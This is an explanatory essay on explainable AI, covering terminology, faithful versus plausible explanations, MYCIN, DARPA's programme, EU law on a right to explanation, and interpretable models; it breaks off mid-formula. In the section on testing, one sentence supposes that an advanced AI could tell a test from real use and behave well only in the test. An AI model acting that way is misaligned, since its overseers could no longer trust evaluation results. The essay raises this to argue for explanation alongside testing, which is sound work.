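# Comprehensibility and Explanation in AI and Machine Learning: The Research Theme and Its Workshops

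## What does it mean for a person to understand an AI system?

Research on comprehensibility and explanation in artificial intelligence (AI), usually called explainable AI or XAI, studies how people can understand what AI systems do and why. Some researchers build systems that people can read. Others write programs that explain systems nobody can read, or run experiments to test whether explanations help people understand. The field draws on computer science, psychology and philosophy, and researchers exchange many of their ideas at workshops, which are small meetings on one theme, usually held alongside a large AI conference.

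In this field, an explanation is an account, given to a person, of why or how a system produced an output. Comprehensibility is how well people can understand what a system has learned or produced. Both definitions depend on what "understand" means, and people may want to understand different things about the same system.

### A loan decision

A bank that wants a computer to decide on loan applications can start with its records of many past loans, which show each applicant's income, debts, late payments and years in the job, and whether the applicant repaid the loan. In a process called training, a machine-learning program adjusts a set of numbers or rules until they reproduce the recorded outcomes reasonably well. The result is a model, a function that turns inputs (the facts about a new applicant) into an output (approve or refuse). The program fits this function to the data without anyone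 at the bank writing it.

The model might be a decision tree, which is a chart of questions. The first question might be "Do debts exceed 40 per cent of income?", with one branch for yes and one for no. Each branch leads to another question or to a verdict. A clerk can work through a small tree by hand. Or the model might be a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a value on to the next layer. Training sets the weights. The clerk could in principle do these calculations too, but there may be millions of them, and usually no single weight represents anything like "too much debt".

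A black box is a model that turns inputs into outputs in a way a person cannot follow. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) gives two reasons for this, taken from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin: the owner keeps the workings secret, or they are too complex for anyone to understand. If the bank licenses its model from a vendor, the model may be a black box to the bank even if it is only a six-question tree. Sokol and Flach also treat opacity as a matter of degree. Someone who can read a tree diagram and knows what the questions mean can understand a small tree without further explanation, but as the tree grows, most readers can no longer follow it, even though nothing is hidden.

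Now the model refuses an applicant, Anna, and she wants to understand why. An explanation of a single output like this is called a local explanation. For example, Anna might learn that her debts came to 43 per cent of her income and that the model would have approved her at 39 per cent.

A regulator instead wants to know how the model behaves as a whole, such as which applicants it tends to refuse and whether the self-employed fare worse. That requires a global explanation. Anna's answer does not provide one, because debts may count for little for someone who has had the same job for twenty years.

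The engineer who has to repair the model needs to understand its internal workings, the rules or weights it computes with. Sokol and Flach use a light switch to illustrate how this differs from the regulator's knowledge. Someone with a functional understanding knows that flipping the switch lights the bulb. Someone with a structural understanding knows about circuits and current, and can apply that knowledge to other devices.

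The bank's directors want grounds for trusting the model, which is the vaguest of the four aims. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asked what trust could mean here. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust without an explanation. Trust could also depend on which cases the model gets wrong. Relying on the model adds no errors if it goes wrong only where human loan officers do, but if it fails on cases they get right, there is a reason to keep people watching it.

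A readable mechanism doesn't settle the matter either, because a person could know every weight in a model's formula and still be wrong to trust it. Lipton's example was FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which trained its models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as one reason. Such a model is essentially a weighted sum of facts about the borrower. One of those facts is the debt ratio, which a borrower can improve by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before. This raises the score without changing the borrower's ability to repay.

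### Opaque, interpretable, comprehensible

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, a short position paper for a workshop in Bari, Italy, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) sorted systems by what the user gets from them.

An *opaque* system shows the user nothing about how it turns inputs into outputs. The term covers both licensed products whose workings are secret and black boxes that stay obscure even to someone who opens them. An *interpretable* system is one whose mathematics the user can see, study and understand. Regression models qualify because anyone with some statistics can compare the weights and see which inputs matter most, but deep neural networks are not interpretable for most users.

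A *comprehensible* system emits symbols along with its output, mostly words but sometimes pictures, and the user works out from these how the output relates to the input. The idea has been linked to criteria for machine learning that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. If the bank's network returned "refused" together with "high debt" and "two late payments", it would be comprehensible. Comprehensibility comes in degrees because it depends on the user, and users differ in what they know and in how loose a connection they will accept.

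A system can therefore be comprehensible while its mechanism stays hidden. The paper's example is a doctor, whom most patients regard as a kind of black box that takes in symptoms and test results and produces a diagnosis. When the doctor names the diagnosis and the main indicators behind it, the patient can follow without being told how the tests work. With a colleague, the same doctor can outline the technical reasoning from symptoms and results to diagnosis, and the colleague can check it. The bank's network is like the doctor talking to the patient, since adding words left its weights as unreadable as before.

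However, the definition doesn't require the words to name what actually caused the network's output. A system that printed "high debt" under every refusal would still meet it, because users would have symbols to reason about.

Doran and colleagues worried that interpretable and comprehensible systems both leave the user to put the explanation together, so two analysts with different background knowledge may put together different ones. They therefore proposed a fourth notion, the "truly explainable" system, in which a reasoning program takes the emitted symbols, looks up how they are related in a store of knowledge about the subject, and derives a line of argument that leads to the decision. For Anna, the argument might be that high debt leaves little slack in a budget, that late payments suggest the slack has already gone, and that a new loan would therefore probably fail. In 2017 this was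 a proposal with a diagram, without a working system or an experiment. The explanation may still differ from how the network reached its refusal, because the argument is derived from the knowledge store.

They did not think an explanation has to be complete. A doctor may simplify a complex diagnosis to fit what the patient already believes, or leave out alarming details that make no difference to the treatment, and perhaps machines should do the same.

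The paper also reports a small study of word counts in conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in four fields: computational linguistics, machine learning with neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science. The search covered fragments of words ("explain" or "explanation", "interpret", "compreh"), and the counts were adjusted to make years and conferences comparable. The "explain" words were clearly more frequent in cognitive science than in the other three fields. At NIPS, the neural-network conference, their frequency rose briefly in 2008 and slightly in 2016. The paper also lists words that appeared unusually often within twenty words of a match. In cognitive science these included "participant", "task" and "effect". In the other fields they were about models and data, with more about features and examples in computational linguistics and more about methods, algorithms and results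 at NIPS.

Such a search can't show much, because its terms also match unrelated uses. "Compreh" matches "comprehensive" and "reading comprehension", a standard task for language software. "Explain" matches the "explained variance" of statistics and phrases such as "as we explain below". Cognitive scientists work on explaining minds, as Doran and colleagues pointed out, so their field's lead in the results doesn't indicate a greater interest in explainable machines. It is also unclear what was counted, since the abstract mentions paper titles and the body mentions proceedings. The body is probably right, because a window of twenty words makes little sense for a title. Doran and colleagues themselves called the search shallow. They read the results as a sign that researchers sometimes want to probe a mechanism and sometimes want to know how one particular input led to its output. That distinction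 is sensible, but word clouds are weak evidence for it, and the typology has to rest on the example of the doctor and others like it.

### Other uses of the same words

The typology was a response to a complaint by Lipton, who had noticed that papers at machine-learning conferences described models as interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims were only quasi-scientific. Reading the literature convinced him that the term was ill-defined.

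Lipton divides the meanings of interpretability into two groups. The first is transparency, which means understanding how the model works. It can apply to the whole model (a person could step through the full calculation in reasonable time), to its parts (each input and each weight has a plain meaning), or to the training procedure (there is a proof that it will settle on a single solution). The second is post-hoc interpretability, which means information extracted after training, such as a sentence, a picture or a similar past case. Post-hoc interpretability doesn't require transparency. People, for example, explain their decisions even though nobody can read the brain processes behind them.

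Researchers often say that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are more interpretable than neural networks, but Lipton argued that this depends on what "interpretable" means. Mathematicians do understand the training of linear models better. But a person can't hold in mind a linear model with thousands of heavily engineered inputs, and an unwieldy decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He asked authors to define the term before making claims about interpretability.

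In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) distinguished passive interpretability from active explainability. Interpretability is the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer, and it comes from the model's design. Explainability covers any procedure that clarifies how the model functions. They reserved "comprehensibility" for a learning algorithm's ability to represent what it has learned in a form that people understand. Their definition of explainable AI also includes the audience, because the same details can be clear to a statistician and useless to someone else.

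These schemes classify the same system differently. Doran and colleagues would call the bank's network, with its printed reasons, comprehensible but not interpretable. Lipton would call it interpretable post hoc but not transparent, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would call it explainable but not interpretable. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, so his classification would depend on whether the printed reasons convey the cause.

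Sokol and Flach counted seventeen terms in use, including "intelligibility" and "sensemaking", and found circular definitions among them, such as defining a thing as explainable when people can interpret it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes a 2017 House of Lords review in which expert witnesses used the terms "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability", sometimes interchangeably.

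### What people ask for when they ask why

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another, because he thought most XAI researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He argued that the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

Miller considered the most important finding to be that explanations are contrastive. People ask why something happened rather than something else they had expected. Miller calls the event that occurred the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil". In his running example, a program sorts pictures of small creatures, and a user asks why it labelled one a spider instead of a beetle. The answer is that the creature has eight legs and beetles have six. It need not mention wings, eyes or stingers, although a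 full account of the classification would have to include them.

The right answer to a why-question depends on the foil. Miller asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving it closed. If the alternative was switching on the air conditioning, it doesn't answer the question, since the heat explains both. Anna's question also has several possible foils. She may wonder why the bank refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her but approved a colleague on the same salary, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year. A program that answers only "Why refused?" has to guess which of these she means. Some scholars in Miller's survey don't accept that every why-question has a hidden contrast. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber hold that people who ask out of plain curiosity often just want to know how a fact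 came about.

Explanations are also selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they pick one or two causes from a possibly infinite list. Cognitive biases influence which ones they pick. Causes also satisfy people better than statistics do. If Anna is told that "12 per cent of applicants like you default", she will still ask why they default. Explanation is also social, in that explainers fit their account to what they believe the listener already knows. Miller therefore concludes that printing out a model's whole chain of causes does not yet explain anything.

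All this evidence is about people talking to people. Miller argues that it carries over to machines, partly because research suggests that people ascribe human traits to artificial agents and so expect the same sort of explanation from them. That seems a reasonable assumption, but only experiments with users can show whether contrastive and selective explanations make anyone better at working with a loan model.

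### Plausible and faithful

Selection carries a risk because, as Miller noted, the explainer and the listener may have different goals. An explainer who wants to win trust may do better with a convincing but less likely explanation than with the true cause. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language-processing software, distinguishes how convincing an explanation is to people (plausibility) from how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output (faithfulness).

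Suppose Anna's postcode tipped the network towards refusal and the printed reason was "high debt". That reason is plausible but unfaithful, and she may spend two years paying off debts to no purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that being plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination possible for an explanation in that case. Lipton had similarly warned in 2016 that developers who tune explanations until people are satisfied may end up, deliberately or not, with misleading ones. He compared them to admissions officers whose appeals to "leadership" or "originality" disguise discrimination by race or gender.

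People cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful or only plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. User ratings therefore measure plausibility. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons. The system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they make better decisions even though every explanation they saw was false.

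Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates what the model does, so it leaves something out and will be wrong for some inputs. They thought researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of using counterexamples to refute one method after another.

### The vocabulary in 2025 and 2026

In a technical specification on the subject published in September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC concede that the field suffers from "terminological inconsistency" (ISO/IEC, 2025). They adopt "explainability" as the umbrella term, meaning the property of a system that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour.

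In the March 2025 draft of the document, ISO/IEC distinguish a rationale, which identifies what affected a decision, from a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision whether or not they affected it. Under the draft's definition, an explanation can express either one. "High debt" could therefore count as an explanation of why Anna was refused even if the decision was based on her postcode, provided that high debt was a sufficient ground for refusing.

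Researchers still disagreed after the specification appeared. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at one of the main machine-learning conferences, find no consensus even on what constitutes an explanation. They had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024, and only 11 per cent of the papers contained a formal definition of what they were trying to achieve. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them. An error rate of about 12 per cent is as large as the finding, so "few papers" is a safer reading than "11 per cent". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) sets its own definitions for seven terms because existing usage is inconsistent. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, reports that some authors still separate interpretability from explainability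 while others use the terms interchangeably.

Researchers agree more than their terminology suggests. The 2019 survey proposed that explanation is relative to an audience. By 2025 this idea was part of the ISO/IEC definition, and Moshkovitz and colleagues base their whole argument on it. The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations has also lasted. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, apply it almost unchanged to the explanations that language models give of their own answers, and so does the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026).

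Researchers agree on what faithfulness means but not on how to test for it. As the thesis explains, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to the next. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that a faithful explanation can still be useless. If the network refused Anna because of her age, telling her so is accurate, but she can do nothing about it.

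## Why did making AI understandable become a research subject?

In the 1970s, researchers first encountered explanations that were accurate but of little use, in programs whose workings anyone could print out.

### MYCIN and the rules nobody could teach

These programs were expert systems, which apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. Researchers at Stanford University built one of them, MYCIN, to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. A doctor answered its questions about a patient, and it applied its rules to the answers. Its builders wanted it to explain its actions partly so that people would use it. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected both specialists and people seeking advice to accept such a program more readily if it could do so.

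A doctor could respond to any of MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reproduces a session about a patient called J. Smith. When MYCIN asks whether Smith is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed, and prints the rule that connects the two. A second WHY brings up the next rule, which uses immunosuppression to determine whether Smith has received corticosteroids. A third brings up a rule that uses the finding about steroids. If the patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, this rule suggests three kinds of bacteria, with a weight of 0.4 for *E. coli*. After the session, the doctor could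 also ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion or why it had not asked about something.

These traces were faithful because the program had used the rules it printed. But they explained "why" in only one sense, by showing which rule needed a fact and what that rule drew a conclusion about. William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, discovered how limited this was when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules.

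One of MYCIN's rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." MYCIN could print this rule and nothing more. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but its text doesn't include that reason. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that in April 1975, three months after joining the project, he wrote an essay on why this simple rule was so difficult to understand.

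A student who has only the rule must memorize it and can't tell when to break it. A doctor who knows the reason can see that stained teeth may be acceptable if no other drug will save the child. The person who maintains the program has the same problem as the student. If chemists produced a form of the drug that stayed out of the bones, the maintainer would need to know the reason for the rule to see that it didn't apply to the new form.

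Besides medical facts, MYCIN also lacked a record of the doctor's plan behind its rules. The order of the conditions inside a rule often reflected such a plan, for example to establish that the patient has meningitis before asking which type. MYCIN tried the rules in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them, so it could ask about alcoholism before steroids only because one rule had a lower number than another. The rules also didn't contain the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

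Clancey found that physicians very often could not justify rules they believed and followed, because the steps in between are the same for every patient and nobody needs to go through them each time. Writing down every step would not have solved the problem. A full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon gets into chemical bonding, but most people are satisfied once they learn that the drug can stain children's teeth.

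Clancey therefore proposed that an explanation should connect a rule to a pattern the listener already knows, in this case that doctors avoid drugs with undesirable effects on the body. He described a program that did something similar for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It restated their conditions as steps in the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program explained a rule linking alcoholism to one type of bacterium by printing that alcoholism lets organisms from the throat and mouth reach the lungs and leaves the patient open to infection.

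A satisfying explanation can still be false. For a long time, medical students learned to think of bacteria as "eating glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited that account, but it still works as a memory aid. In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues thought of explanations of rules as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993, he called them design rationales, which help later readers see why someone wrote a rule and improve it, but don't prove the rule right.

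### Accuracy was easier to score

Getting rules from specialists was slow. Machine learning derived rules or weights from data instead, and its results were simple to compare. Researchers could hold back some of the records, run the model on them and count the errors. The bank in the loan example can do this with its old loans in seconds, and two research groups testing the same model on the same records will get the same error count.

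To score comprehensibility, researchers would have had to agree on a test, recruit readers and give them time to study the model, and the result would still have depended on who the readers were. Michie asked for that kind of evidence in his 1988 criteria, but most researchers reported accuracy, which they were already measuring.

Researchers could neglect comprehensibility without ever deciding it was unimportant. If making a model harder to read raised its accuracy by half a percentage point, the results table showed only the gain in accuracy. Well before 2010, researchers seeking accuracy were moving towards models such as large collections of decision trees that vote on each case. A person can read any one of the trees but can't follow several hundred at once.

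Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, made the loss of comprehensibility much harder to overlook. In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, with an error rate of about 15 per cent against about 26 per cent for the runner-up. Few researchers would turn down an improvement of that size. But the network had about 60 million weights, and someone who wanted to know why it had labelled a photograph "leopard" had no equivalent of MYCIN's WHY command. A printout of the whole calculation would have been as faithful as MYCIN's traces but far less readable.

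### The DARPA programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, drew up a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The military worried that autonomous systems would be of limited use if they couldn't explain their decisions and actions to the people who work with them, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) summarises. The programme did much to spread the abbreviation XAI, and workshops on the subject multiplied in the same years.

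In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha gave the aim as systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. Trust has to be appropriate because a user who trusts a bad system is worse off than one who doesn't. Some of the research teams worked on models that are easier to explain and on interfaces for presenting explanations. The programme also funded work on the psychology of explanation, which Clancey's experience with GUIDON suggests was worthwhile.

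David Gunning's programme update of November 2017 lists questions that users should be able to get answered, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" MYCIN could answer the first, in its narrow sense. The second is the contrastive question that Miller found to be central to everyday explanation. Answering the question about failure requires a global explanation, and answering the one about correcting errors requires some understanding of the mechanism.

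When the programme ended, its managers reported mixed results. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that gave only decisions. However, explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. The managers also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user and task. The four years of work therefore met DARPA's aim of making systems more useful to the people operating them, but only under some conditions.

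### European law

European law is concerned with the people affected by a decision, such as Anna, the refused loan applicant, rather than the operators DARPA had in mind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

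Lawyers argued for years over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Article 22(3) requires at least three safeguards: human intervention, a chance to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. It doesn't mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but recitals are part of an EU law's preamble and guide its interpretation without creating duties of their own. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the regulation therefore contained no right to have a particular decision explained, only a right to general information about how the system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if a person can use it to exercise her other rights, and that such information is effectively an explanation.

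According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The ruling left open how much the person may be told.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with that question. A mobile operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a phone contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and refused to disclose more, claiming the rest was a trade secret. Yet the information it did supply suggested that her credit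 standing was very good.

An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check what the company told her.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result in their own case. Its view of what counts as an explanation is close to Clancey's. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not qualify, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might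 be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have altered the result. The 39 per cent debt threshold Anna learned of is this kind of explanation.

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, but the judgment contains no test for distinguishing a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. If the company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

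The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. In the loan example, this protects the bank. Article 86 protects Anna. Its current wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, entitles a person to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 also covers decisions a loan officer makes based on the system's output, many of which the GDPR would not cover. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such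 a right.

Neither duty has any practical force yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law published on 24 July 2026, postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 13. The date for credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028, a year later than the original date given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The stated reason was that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

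Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. When the delay was still a proposal, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) noted that Article 86 might already apply without binding anyone.

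Even after that date, under the amended transitional rules, a high-risk system that was already on the market falls under the Act only once its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that keeps its old scoring system unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 86. Until Article 86 applies, Anna has to rely on the GDPR and the ruling in CK's case, which the delay does not affect.

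### Different reasons for wanting an explanation

The motives for making AI understandable call for different explanations, and researchers who say only that AI "needs to be explainable" tend to conflate these motives.

To contest a decision, a person needs an explanation of her own case that she can act on or dispute. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it campaigned for Article 86 because consumers who can't see why a decision went against them can't challenge an unfair or mistaken one. An explanation for this purpose can be short, but it has to be faithful to how the decision was made.

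An engineer looking for faults can tolerate much more detail, because she is trying to find anything the model should not rely on, such as postcodes.

Scientists may want to understand a model because it has learned something they don't know. Even when a model accurately predicts which compounds will kill a bacterium, chemists will want to know which molecular features it relies on.

Safety oversight has become a more prominent motive as AI systems have taken on longer tasks with less supervision. The people responsible for such a system want to know whether the causes of its good behaviour will still operate in situations nobody has tried. This is a question about how the system works internally, and probably the hardest of these demands to meet.

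### Could testing replace explanation?

Some critics think explanation is the wrong thing to ask for. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long managed without it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium steadies a patient's mood. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked. On this view, a regulator should test the loan model the same way, by running it on large numbers of applications, comparing refusal rates between groups, following the repayments, and repeating the exercise every year. Such an audit doesn't require access to the weights, and a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can't affect its results.

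Testing seems to be the right way to judge whether a model works, and nobody should accept a good explanation in its place. But outcome audits can miss mistakes, as the loan example shows. The bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it has refused almost everyone under 25 for years and the model has learned to do the same. The records contain hardly any repayments by young borrowers, so an outcome audit can't show that the refusals were mistakes. The bank could test this by lending to some young applicants at random, but first someone has to suspect that age is the problem. An explanation showing that the model relies on age would give them a reason to suspect it.

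Test results also hold only for conditions like those of the test. Human bodies respond to aspirin much the same from decade to decade, but borrowers change their behaviour in a recession or when they learn how credit scoring works. An advanced AI system that can tell a test from real use might also behave well only in the test.

Even if an audit showed that Dun & Bradstreet's scores were right 95 per cent of the time, CK would not know whether hers was among the other 5 per cent. The CJEU took the view that people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't make full use of their right to contest it. A defender of testing could reply that CK needs a human reviewer rather than a reason, but she could hardly tell the reviewer what to look at without knowing what had counted against her.

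These replies show that testing leaves some questions open, but not that current explanations are good enough to answer them.

### When correctness is settled

In mathematics, a test of correctness can be nearly perfect. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the ones before. But people want more from a proof than a guarantee that it is correct.

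Mathematicians wanted more from a proof than correctness long before AI wrote proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The proof caused a controversy, but William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in 1994 that this had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct. People wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and they could not learn that from a computer's check of a very large number of cases.

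The computer-checked AI proofs of autumn 2026 raise the same issue on a larger scale. In October, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, along with a version that Lean had checked. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of small constraints. It held that the time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the number of values in the worst case. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

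The hypothesis was known to be false without a simpler proof, but a shorter argument makes it easier to see the key idea, which people can then teach or try on another problem. The formal version, like one of MYCIN's traces, contains every step, but the reader still has to work out which ones matter.

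## Can a model be built so that people can read it?

Keeping a model short is one way to spare readers a trace with thousands of steps. Researchers call such models inherently interpretable, or interpretable by design. An explanation copied from such a model is faithful, as MYCIN's traces were, but it can be as unhelpful as the bare rule about tetracycline.

### Four kinds of readable model

A decision tree is readable because each case follows a single path through it. A clerk handling Anna's application needs to answer only the questions on its path.

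A rule list is a series of if-then rules, read from the top until one fits. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. These rules are the entire model, which a program called CORELS found in data from Florida. Each rule applies only to people who didn't fit the ones above it, so nobody could understand the fortieth rule in a list without reading the previous 39.

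Another of Rudin's examples is a scoring system, which awards points to estimate the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Having at least two prior arrests adds a point, and so does being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older subtracts one, and two further items about past arrests are worth a point each. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9 per cent, and a total of 2 means 73.1 per cent. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests therefore scores 2 if neither of the further items applies, and he can check the sum himself.

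Additive models replace the points with curves. A generalized additive model has the form

g(expected output) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each x is one fact about the case, each f is a curve for that fact alone, b is a constant, and g is a fixed function that relates the sum to, for instance, a probability. If all the curves are straight lines, this is a linear model, and a scoring system is a linear model with small whole numbers, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) sets out. In the bank's model, the curve for debts might stay flat up to 30 per cent of income and then climb steeply. Anna could find her 43 per cent on the graph and read off what it cost her.

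But a sum of separate curves can't show how one factor changes the effect of another. Suppose debts matter less for people who have held the same job for twenty years. The curve for debts can't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on the job. The bank can add a term that combines the two factors, but that term needs a two-dimensional chart, which is harder to read.

### How long is too long?

Rudin relies on an old finding from psychology that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested the effect of an explanation's length directly. They gave people recruited online 2, 6 or 10 lines of if-then rules about an alien's diet or medicines, along with a recommendation, and asked whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Each extra line added three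 to four seconds to people's response time, while accuracy fell only slightly.

So there was no sudden collapse at seven lines. However, ten lines is still short, Narayanan and colleagues excluded people who failed the practice questions, and checking one case is easier than understanding how a whole model behaves. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people took 12 to 15 seconds longer when a combination of conditions had its own name, as it might in a tidy program, than when it was written out.

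The limit also depends on what the reader wants. A balanced tree with 4,096 endpoints requires only twelve questions about any one applicant, so Anna could still follow why she was refused. The regulator, who wants to know how the tree treats the self-employed, would have to go through thousands of paths. With an additive model of sixty curves, the regulator can inspect the curves one at a time, but Anna would have to follow a sum of sixty numbers to understand her result.

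Programs that learn trees usually add one condition at a time, taking whichever looks best at that moment, and this can produce needlessly long models. Rudin writes that they may use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. She wants programs to search for the model that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. The search is very hard in general, though CORELS finished it in under a minute on the Florida data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that optimise for small size take significantly longer to train.

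### A neural network turned into a tree

Researchers can train a complex model and then train a simpler one to imitate it, rather than searching for a short model from scratch. This is called distillation. Frosst and Hinton (2017) did this at Google Brain in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. They thought it wise to stop trying to understand a deep network through its individual units, because each unit's effect depends on all the others in its layer.

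In an ordinary tree, a node tests one fact and sends the case left or right. In a soft tree, each node uses the whole input to compute a probability of going right:

p = σ(x·w + b)

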